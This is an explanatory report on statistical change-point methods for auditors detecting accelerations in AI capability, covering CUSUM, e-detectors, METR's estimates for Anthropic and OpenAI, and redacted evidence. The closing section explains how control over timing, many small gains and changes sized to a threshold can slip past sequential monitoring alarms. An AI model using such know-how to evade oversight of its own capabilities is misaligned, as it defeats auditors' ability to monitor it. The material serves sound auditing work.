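Making false alarms a hundred times rarer only doubles the detection delay, but a jump half as large takes four times as many scores to detect. Because the delay is counted in scores, its length in time depends on how often the auditor tests. An auditor who tests monthly needs about nine months to detect a 4-point jump, while one who tests only at six-monthly releases needs more than four years.

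The formula assumes that the auditor knows both averages and the scatter, and that the developer does not adapt the size of the change to the test. Few auditors of AI companies know the old average well, so they need methods that work without it.

### Trying every possible change point

The generalised likelihood ratio method, or GLR, replaces the known baseline with a search. The auditor splits the record at every possible point, fits one average to the scores before the split and another to those after it, and measures how much better two averages explain the scores than one. The split with the largest improvement is the best guess at the change point. For bell-shaped scores with known scatter, the evidence for a split is

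k × m / (k + m) × (difference between the averages)² / (2σ²)

where k is the number of scores before the split and m the number after it.

In the ten scores above, the best split is after month 6, where k is 6, m is 4 and the averages differ by 8.75 points. The evidence comes to 5.7. If the auditor had run this calculation every month with the CUSUM threshold of 4.6, the alarm would have come in month 10, two months later than with a known baseline. A fair threshold would be higher than 4.6, because searching many splits makes it more likely to find a large difference by chance.

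The factor k × m / (k + m) is smaller than k however many later scores there are, so the average evidence for an 8-point jump is at most about 2 per early score.

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) presents a similar test for pass-or-fail results. At each split, it uses Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely chance alone would be to divide the total number of passes so unevenly between the two parts. This calculation doesn't depend on the unknown pass rate. In the paper's simulations, the test did almost as well as CUSUM when the change came late, but poorly when it came early.

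An auditor with few early results can miss a large jump, even with unlimited later results. Suppose a model passes 30% of tasks before a jump and 60% after it, and the auditor has only five results from before the jump. Even if the auditor knows when the jump happened, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if the model failed all five early tasks, which happens 17% of the time. With 20 early results, the auditor would detect the jump 77% of the time.

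Ross and colleagues chose their thresholds by simulating a million sequences with a 50% pass rate, aiming for a false-alarm interval of 500 observations. The actual interval was 500 at that rate but about 1,000 at a pass rate of 1%, so the test signals a change less readily than intended when passes are rare. This is a drawback for an auditor looking for a new dangerous ability, since earlier models may have failed nearly every task.

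### Updating the baseline along the way

Douglas Hawkins proposed a self-starting CUSUM in 1987. After a warm-up of at least three scores, it compares each new score with the average and standard deviation of all the scores before it.

An average of a few scores is unreliable, so the method corrects for how many there are. As Lombard and Hawkins describe it, the user subtracts the average of the earlier scores from the new score, divides by the standard deviation of the earlier scores and multiplies by √((n − 1)/n), where n is the number of scores so far, including the new one. If nothing has changed, the result follows Student's t distribution, which allows for small samples. The user converts it to the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution and feeds that value into an ordinary CUSUM.

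If the scores follow a bell curve, the false-alarm interval is exactly the same as with a known baseline, even though the method starts with only three scores. But it detects a jump more slowly, as seen in the ten scores.

| Month | Score | Average of earlier scores | Corrected value | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 58 | 50.0 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 60 | 51.1 | 1.74 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 57 | 52.3 | 0.87 | 3.2 |
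| 10 | 60 | 52.8 | 1.31 | 3.8 |

The sum never reaches 4.6. The score of 60 in month 10 adds less than the same score did in month 8 because three high scores have since raised the average and widened the scatter. If a jump comes early and the alarm does not go off soon, the method absorbs the new level into the baseline and becomes less and less likely to detect it. The method cannot detect a jump that came before the warm-up. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) adds that the user still has to specify what the series will look like after the change, which is generally unknown.

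Statisticians have also disagreed about the false-alarm guarantee. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer objected in 2015 that two people using the method would have different false-alarm rates if their first few readings differed. Lombard and Hawkins replied that each user should collect new warm-up readings after every alarm, so that the differences average out over many runs. This is a good answer for a factory, but an AI auditor has only one early record for each company and cannot collect another. The guarantee then holds on average across many companies, but the false-alarm rate for any one company depends on its first few scores.

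### Betting against a stated ceiling

Most of the methods so far assume that scores follow a bell curve or are independent. Shin and colleagues' e-detectors avoid both assumptions by treating the test as a series of bets.

An e-process can be thought of as the record of a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, the gambler has no more than one unit on average, whenever they stop. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the claim.

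Since the change could come at any time, an e-detector adds a new gambler at each observation and sums their wealth. If nothing has changed, the total after n observations averages at most n. An alarm that goes off when the total reaches 1,000 therefore has a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 observations. The auditor doesn't need to track each gambler separately, because the total follows a simple rule:

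new total = L × (old total + 1)

where L is the factor by which the latest observation multiplies everyone's money.

Shin and colleagues tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team that had a poor season in 2010–11. The researchers defined "no change" as losing by an average of at least one point per game, and looked for a shift to winning by an average of more than one. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points. The method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

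The user has to state the baseline as a ceiling, such as "the average is no higher than 50", because the method does not learn it from the data. An auditor could take this ceiling from a company's own claims about its models. If the auditor's only other assumption is that scores lie between 0 and 100, the largest permitted bet multiplies the money by x/50 for a score of x, so a score of 58 increases it by 16%. In the example, the total would need 15 scores of 58 after the jump to reach 100. CUSUM needed two because it could use the known scatter.

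With an e-detector, an early jump is no harder to detect than a late one, and the alarm will eventually go off even if the jump came before the first score. But it would also go off for a company that had always scored 58. The e-detector is a level alarm with a statistical guarantee, so it can show that scores are above the ceiling but not that they have risen. If the company states a ceiling of 58 after a jump to 58, the auditor learns nothing about the jump.

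### Why early jumps can be undetectable

The detector in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) doesn't need a ceiling on the starting level. It checks the data against every possible constant level and raises an alarm only when they are inconsistent with all of them, so it can detect a rise or a fall from any starting level.

The detector performs well when there is plenty of history. In 4,000 simulated series, the average changed by one or two standard deviations after 500 observations. The detector took 17.3 observations to detect the smaller change, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 13.8 for a known baseline, based on the same ratio as Lorden's. It took 5.2 observations to detect the larger change, compared with a benchmark of 3.5. Not knowing the baseline therefore added only two to four observations to the delay.

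With little history, no method can do well. Saha and Ramdas point out that an immediate change is "indistinguishable" from no change, and they prove a limit for changes that come soon after the start. It applies to any detector that can start from an unknown level and has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm. If T observations come before the change, then

chance of ever raising the alarm ≤ (T × D + log 2) / log(1/α)

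Here D is the divergence with the old and new scores swapped, which makes no difference in the monthly example. The table gives the limit for that example with a false-alarm probability of 1%.

| Scores before the jump | 2-point jump | 4-point jump | 8-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 26% | 58% |
| 3 | 23% | 48% | no limit |
| 5 | 29% | 69% | no limit |
| 10 | 42% | no limit | no limit |

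These are upper limits, so the real chances may be lower. "No limit" means only that the formula gives a figure above 100%. The formula does not depend on the number of scores after the jump, so an auditor with three early scores has at most a 48% chance of detecting a 4-point jump, however many scores they collect after it. Saha and Ramdas prove a similar result for detectors that guarantee a false-alarm interval instead.

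An auditor can get around the limit only by using information from outside the series, such as a trustworthy ceiling or a proxy baseline. Allowing more false alarms raises the limit, but only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of α.

### Fitting a bend after the fact

METR used a different kind of method to find the bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, fitting straight lines to a complete record. In a piecewise-linear fit, an analyst tries each possible date for the bend, fits one line to the points before that date and another to the points after it, and keeps the date that gives the smallest errors. The analyst then checks whether the two lines fit much better than a single line.

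The fit is useful for AI data because it allows for steady growth, so it can test directly for a change of pace. It uses all the points on both sides of the bend and estimates the date of the change, whereas a CUSUM alarm mainly signals that something has changed.

But its error rate applies to a single analysis. If an analyst tests for a change at the 5% level ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that anyone who keeps repeating an ordinary significance test will eventually get a false positive. Ross and colleagues say that an error limit for a record of fixed length does not easily translate into a known interval between false alarms. An auditor who repeats the fit whenever a company releases a model therefore needs stricter thresholds.

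The analyst also has to correct for having searched over many dates. Random scatter often appears to bend somewhere, and the best of twenty dates will look more convincing than one chosen in advance.

Fitting after the fact does not help with a bend near the start either. With only two points before the bend, the analyst cannot estimate the scatter around the old trend. Assuming the scatter was the same before and after would still leave the old slope poorly known.

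### Anytime-valid tests on AI models

Researchers have begun to test AI models with betting methods. These tests are anytime-valid, meaning that their error guarantee holds no matter when the auditor looks at the data or decides to stop. The auditor starts with one unit of wealth and bets against a claim. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the auditor can check after every answer and reject the claim as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

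In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) present a test of whether a model still behaves like an earlier version. The auditor sends the same prompts to both models, and a scoring program rates each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network is trained on the earlier ratings to bet on how the next ones will differ between the models. The auditor can set a tolerance so that small differences do not count.

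They tried it on three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and made ten altered versions of each by training away some of its safety behaviour. They tested each altered Llama version 48 times with up to 2,000 samples, and the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared a model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%. Larger changes took fewer samples to detect, and hundreds of prompts could be enough.

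The auditor must be able to run the baseline model, because the test needs both models' answers to the same new prompts. Old scores are not enough. If the developer has deleted the old model, the auditor cannot run the test. If the developer supplies a version from after the jump, the test will correctly find no difference. The experiments covered toxicity and translation rather than dangerous capabilities, although Richter and colleagues say the method would work for any behaviour that can be scored. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so the auditor still has to check whether the model has become more capable.

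Zhou and colleagues' adaptive audits don't need an earlier model because they compare performance with a fixed threshold. They look for any sizeable group of cases in which an AI system performs below it. The auditor can choose each new case based on earlier results and stop at any time. The audit makes two bets, one against the claim that no such group exists and one against the claim that the auditor's search will find one.

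They first simulated faults in a system answering GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and ran each method 100 times with an error rate of 5%. Some audits reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. They then audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer cases than auditors that followed a fixed plan without knowing where the faults were.

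An auditor could reverse the search and look for groups of tasks on which a model does dangerously well. Like Shin and colleagues' ceiling, this would be a level alarm and would not reveal whether the ability was new. Zhou and colleagues also prove that an auditor who sets a budget of cases in advance can find a fault before using it up, but cannot reliably clear a system before then. Until the budget is used up, no valid test has more than a 5% chance of correctly concluding that the search will fail.

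Two other recent methods shorten a single evaluation, but neither can supply a missing score from an earlier year. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly, then uses the predictions to choose what to ask next. The tester can stop once the margin of error is small enough. *CELEUS* (2026) also uses e-processes, and limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a claim about a model's performance at any point during the evaluation.

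Developers can also use evaluations to decide what to release. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) covers systems that generate answers and check them automatically. Its method turns the checker's scores into an e-process and releases an answer only when the e-process passes 1/α, so the chance of a wrong release is at most α.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers whole product changes at a company such as Spotify, where Schultzberg works. Its decision rule, which is not anytime-valid, uses a record of past launches to estimate how well changes in evaluation scores predict changes in user behavior. A new product change goes straight to users if its score is high enough, is dropped if its score is low enough, and otherwise goes to a live experiment.

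This rule also needs a long history. In simulations with a target error rate of 5%, an average of about 3% of the changes it released were useless or harmful across many simulated companies. But 20% of the companies with 100 past launches exceeded the target, compared with 6% of those with 400. When Schultzberg applied the rule to 183 real headline experiments from the website Upworthy, the evaluation scores predicted clicks so poorly that the rule released nothing without a live experiment.

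Using the rule also stops the company from collecting the history the rule depends on. Changes that go straight to users skip the live experiments that would show whether the scores still predict anything. Schultzberg therefore recommends sending a random share of the approved changes to live experiments.

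## What change-point fits have found in AI capability records

Researchers at Epoch AI and METR have fitted bent lines to three records of AI progress and found faster progress after the bend in all three. The size of the speedup depends heavily on the early figures, which came from a different source in each record.

| Record | Who held the early figures | Bend | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
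|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of many companies' models | Epoch AI, which collected and shared them | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Anthropic's capability index | Anthropic | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | OpenAI | February 2026 | 7.1 |

### Testing a detector on invented progress

Ho and colleagues first checked whether their method could find an acceleration whose date and size they already knew. They simulated model capabilities that rose at a constant rate until a chosen year and at a faster constant rate afterward, while benchmarks grew harder at a constant rate, and generated the scores an outsider would have seen. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, using their stitching equation, and fitted a piecewise-linear curve to the best models of each period. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded a set multiple of the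 first.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The size of the acceleration made little difference, although larger changes are usually much easier to detect. One likely reason is that the method doesn't account for noise. It reports an acceleration as soon as the fitted ratio passes a threshold, and with only a few models after the change, chance can push the ratio that high.

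The false alarms fit that explanation. When Ho and colleagues generated histories with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that progress has sped up, and the method detects every real acceleration. In 100 such cases, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They call the method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that sequential tests might do better.

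### The bend of 2024

On real scores, the same method found that the best models improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. The ratio is 1.95, just below Ho and colleagues' threshold of 2. If the earlier rate had been about 2% lower, the method would have flagged the change.

Epoch AI ran some of the underlying tests itself under consistent conditions and collected the other results from outside sources, which often gave different models different tools. These differences add noise to the early record, but the code is public, so anyone who disagrees with a choice can change it and rerun the analysis.

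Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends most on the comparison period. Over the whole record, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so doubling that pace would mean reaching 1.10. The threshold is 0.70 units a year if the baseline is the period before April 2024, and 1.38 if it is the period since the bend. A claim that progress has "doubled" is therefore incomplete without the baseline rate.

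Ho and colleagues link the faster progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but the bend falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first of these models, o1. The fit itself may explain the gap. If the two lines have to meet, a sudden jump followed by faster growth moves their meeting point to a date before the jump. With slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 units per year, a jump of 0.14 units in September would be enough to put the bend in April. Ho and colleagues rated o1-mini, released that September, 0.35 units above June's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three months at the old pace would account for only about 0.09 of that. Auditors should therefore be careful about inferring a bend's cause from its date.

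METR's separate measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, also suggests a change in 2024. Its doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speed-up. This gives the bend some support, but the evidence is not fully independent because both measures rely on test results for many of the same models.

An industry-wide record can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024 on the LessWrong forum, the user nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. OpenAI's models sped up, overtook the others and became the frontier, while Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company sped up once, possibly because it had begun large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic started later. Anthropic's acceleration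 would then be a delayed version of OpenAI's, rather than a sign that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR studied that later acceleration from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. METR took no payment. It compared growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from March 2024 to October 2025 with growth since then.

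METR's main estimate is that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. The table shows how the estimate changes with the method. For the figures from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines.

| Analysis | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
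| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the change of slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The 95% interval covers only the scatter of the scores around the chosen lines. The range across analysis choices extends much lower, to a 10% speed-up, which an auditor could hardly distinguish from no change. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

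One possible reason for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. A small error in one score can change the ratio substantially. Suppose a company's index rose by 14 points a year for the 19 months to October 2025, then by 26.6 points over the following year, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the October score was 4 points too low, the true gain was 26.2 points before October, not 22.2, and 22.6 points afterwards, not 26.6, so the ratio falls to 1.4.

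The error affects both periods because the October score ends one and begins the next. A single bad score would matter less in a fit to many models, but a run of low scores just before the bend would have a similar effect. If every score before the bend were too low by the same amount, the earlier slope would be correct, but the record would show a jump that never happened.

METR's baseline was the average pace over the 19 months before the faster period, which had already begun a year before the November report. News reports simplified the comparison. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

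### A step or a steeper slope

Anthropic's released models alone could support a different account, in which the company made one large jump and then continued at its old pace. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, a level the line would have reached about five months later. But Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1 point above the line.

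A step and a steeper slope can be hard to tell apart at first. In the table, one invented company jumps by 6 points and then keeps gaining 14 points a year, while the other makes no jump but starts gaining 28 points a year.

| Months after the change | Total gain with a step | Total gain with a steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| 8 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
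| 12 | 20.0 | 28.0 |

At five months the two companies' scores look the same, so an auditor who has only those scores cannot tell which company will gain 14 points over the next year and which will gain 28. The auditor needs later scores to tell them apart, and a company's latest scores often come from its unreleased models.

METR had access to such models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they rule out a one-time jump followed by a return to the old pace. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in an earlier safety report, to about 1.9.

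Data on the unreleased models do not rule out a step combined with a steeper slope. dprkay's version has a substantial jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The ratio is 1.69 if the faster growth begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gives researchers time to benefit from using it. Both ratios are well within METR's interval. They suggest some of what METR's main fit treats as faster growth may be a one-time gain.

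METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. This makes it less likely that Anthropic simply built a much larger model. But dprkay finds METR's conclusion hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's large lead over Opus 4.7. One possible explanation is that Anthropic used unusually little computing power for Opus 4.7.

Two unreleased models on METR's chart have the same dates as released models, and dprkay thinks each is a different checkpoint from the same pretraining as its released counterpart. Their scores differ from those of the released versions by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If dprkay is right, counting each pair as two separate models makes the later slope look more certain than it is.

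For a fair comparison, an auditor also needs unreleased models from before the bend. Otherwise the fit compares what the company had released before the bend with what it had built afterward. If a company typically holds its best model for three months before release and improves by 14 points a year, this difference alone adds 3.5 points to the later scores. The auditor also has to date every model the same way, either by release or by first internal use.

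### What Anthropic removed

METR saw much more than the index. In a description quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says the data included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, and forecasts for a future model. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

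The missing estimates of algorithmic progress could show whether Anthropic's methods had improved in a single step or had been improving steadily faster. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

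We also can't tell from the bend alone what caused it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains possible.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

METR's estimate matters in practice because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, set at twice the company's fastest earlier sustained pace of progress. Using the fastest pace keeps ordinary progress from looking like a doubling after an unusually slow year. It also requires the longest record, because the auditor has to know the pace of every earlier period to identify the fastest.

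In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning models scored too high on them for further gains to show.

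*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below the threshold of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

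In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that it "looks like" the company had crossed the threshold (quoted by Mowshowitz).

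The available figures don't show whether the ratio reached the threshold of 2. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, and so does its wider range across analysis choices. METR also compared the new pace with only one earlier period. If Anthropic had sustained a faster pace than that at some other earlier time, the ratio that counts for the threshold would be lower than 1.9.

"Twice as fast" can also refer to two baselines. The threshold uses Anthropic's past pace, while the claim in the August report, as Benzinga describes it, uses the pace Anthropic would have had without AI. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as in the past, which puts the company at the threshold, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the company would still have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has made it only 1.67 times as fast. An auditor can measure the past pace if the company kept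 its records, but can only estimate the pace without AI.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI kept the entire loss record private until November 2026, when it published the figures to support proposed limits on the pace of AI development. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, it fell by about 2% a year before the bend and 14% a year after it. The early decline was so slow that small changes in the early rate have a large effect on the ratio of the later rate to the early one.

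Unlike METR's estimate for Anthropic, this fit left out the company's unreleased model, although the chart shows it. Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model, so the recent improvement does not depend on including it.

The ratio of 7.1 is sensitive to small errors because its divisor, the earlier slope, is very small. If the earlier loss had fallen by 0.032 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 4.9. If it had fallen by 0.012, the ratio would be 13. METR now puts the acceleration at about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The difference between the slopes, 0.134 a year, is a steadier measure because the same errors would move it only to 0.124 or 0.144.

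OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o could also have made the earlier slope too flat. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If OpenAI measured loss per token without correcting for this, the figures would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The correct early slope would then be steeper and the ratio lower.

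The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

### Catching up after a stall

Another objection is that the early period may not be a fair baseline, even if the figures are correct. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years before the bend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together at once. If gw is right, the bend would mark when OpenAI fixed the problem and used its backlog of ideas and computing power.

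The timing is plausible. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its problems and then scale up, perhaps in overlapping stages. gw does not claim that this definitely happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

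METR's slopes show how much a stall could matter. The fitted line fell by 0.044 over the two years before February 2026 and by another 0.117 over the next nine months, for a total of 0.161. A company whose loss had fallen steadily by 0.059 a year since February 2024 would have had the same total drop without any bend. OpenAI's recent pace is 2.7 times that steady pace, which is still fast but much less extraordinary than 7.1 times its pace before the bend.

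The record before the stall is too short to show whether 0.059 a year is the right baseline, because it begins with GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the flat stretch starts with GPT-4. Loss figures for GPT-3 and earlier models on the same code would help show how fast OpenAI progressed when its pretraining was going well. Future models will also help. If OpenAI was catching up, its pace should slow once it has used up the backlog, but if it has found a way to improve pretraining faster in general, the steeper slope should continue.

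Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, allowing a partial comparison with OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR then updated its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thought part of the difference might be that OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. This supports gw's view that OpenAI's early slope was unusually low. But a stall at OpenAI cannot explain any faster fall at Anthropic, so some of the acceleration may not be specific to OpenAI. The two companies measured loss on different data, so the sizes of their improvements are not directly comparable.

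### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's main reply to OpenAI was that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. According to Techkoll, Kaplan points out that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased Anthropic's scores on measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the loss hardly changed.

OpenAI's capability scores began to rise faster in 2024, while its pretraining loss stayed almost flat. In 2026, the loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index had a matching bend, according to Techkoll. An auditor would therefore have found a change point in 2024 or in 2026, depending on which record the company had shared.

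METR had expected the two measures to be somewhat connected, since better text prediction probably reflects some aspects of intelligence. In a December 2026 research note, Megan Kinniment and two METR colleagues suggested a possible reason for the mismatch. Models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, for example to work through a problem step by step. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and both capability indices allow models to write at length. The balance at OpenAI between progress in text prediction and progress in this skill may have shifted over time, so that capability scores rose fairly steadily even as the trend in loss changed.

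METR presented this as a hypothesis. An auditor with access to both OpenAI's older and newer models could test it by giving them the same tasks with a strict limit on answer length. If METR is right, scores under the limit should follow the loss more closely and show a bend in early 2026.

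## How control over timing defeats sequential tests

An AI developer chooses when to train, when to test and which results to hand over. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes quality control, which deals with random faults such as a factory machine slipping out of adjustment, from an inspection game, in which the other side plans around the inspector. As with withheld baselines, there appears to be no documented case of a developer deliberately using these choices to weaken a test, but an ordinary release schedule can weaken one in the same ways by accident. The auditor needs much the same remedies in both cases.

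### Jumps that come before monitoring starts

A test that learns its baseline from the data misses any jump before the first observation, and nuclear inspectors have the same problem. To check whether plutonium is missing from a plant, they measure the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the stock at the end. The difference is rarely zero, because every measurement has error.

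*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) compared several tests on a model of a large plant over 60 periods of five working days. One test predicts each period's difference from the earlier ones and applies CUSUM to the prediction errors. If the operator secretly removed 50 kg of plutonium over the last 40 periods, the test detected the loss 99.9% of the time. If the operator removed the same amount evenly over all 60 periods, the test detected it about 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate. The calculation assumed that nobody recalibrated the instruments, so a steady loss from the first day looked like a constant measurement error. When a loss began on the first day and stopped after 40 periods, the test detected it only after the loss stopped.

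An auditor can avoid this by tying the start of monitoring to an event the developer can't postpone without delaying its own work, such as the first checkpoint of every large training run. If monitoring has already started late, the auditor has to fall back on a proxy baseline, a stated ceiling, or a new test of an older model.

### Many small gains

Suppose an auditor compares each new model with the one before it and raises an alarm if the score rises by more than 4 points. The company's first model scores 40, and each of the next ten scores 3 points higher than the one before.

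| Release | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | – | – |
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 46 | 3 | **6** |
| 3 | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 70 | 3 | 30 |

The previous model is a rolling reference because it changes with every release. With this reference, the alarm never goes off, even though the score rises by 30 points in total. If the auditor keeps the first model as a fixed reference instead, the alarm goes off at the second release.

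Sampling error can set off the alarm even when a developer keeps each true gain below the threshold. If each measured gain has a standard error of 1 point, a true gain of 3 points will come out above 4 about 16% of the time, so at least one of the ten releases would probably set off the alarm by chance. But if the developer instead released thirty models that each gained 1 point, the chance of any alarm would be only about 4%. Frequent releases can avoid the alarm in this way even if the developer has never thought about the auditor's threshold.

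With a fixed reference, however, ordinary progress will eventually set off the alarm. The auditor can allow for this by raising the threshold over time. If the auditor expects 1 point of progress per release and raises the original 4-point threshold by that amount each time, the alarm in the example goes off at the third release. Alternatively, the auditor can move the reference forward only after a full evaluation of the newest model. The alarm then goes off at every second release, and the auditor carries out five full evaluations instead of none. Moving the reference on a calendar date, without an evaluation, would bring back the original weakness.

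The same thing can happen to a pace alarm like Anthropic's, which goes off when the current pace reaches double the fastest earlier pace. A company could speed up 1.9-fold, hold that pace until it counts as the fastest earlier pace, and then speed up 1.9-fold again. It would reach 3.6 times its original pace without setting off the alarm. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the reference period in advance and not changing it.

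Fixed references also get harder to maintain with age, because newer models become too capable for the test to measure. The auditor then has to link a harder test to the same scale or run the old model on the harder test.

### Changes sized to fit the test

Lorden's formula for the detection delay fails if the developer adapts the size of the jump to the test. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) consider an adversary who knows the false-alarm interval and uses it to decide how small to make the change. They prove that the delay can then grow in proportion to the false-alarm interval, rather than to its logarithm.

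They treat the data as a continuous random path that starts to drift upward after the change, which gives exact formulas for CUSUM. If D is the divergence per test and h is the alarm threshold, then

false-alarm interval = (eʰ − h − 1) / D

detection delay = (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / D

The auditor chooses the false-alarm interval, solves the first equation for h and puts the answer into the second. Suppose the interval is 200 tests.

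- If D is 0.5, then eʰ − h − 1 has to equal 100, so h is about 4.66 and the delay is about 7 tests.
- If D is 0.005, then eʰ − h − 1 has to equal 1, so h is about 1.15 and the delay is about 93 tests.

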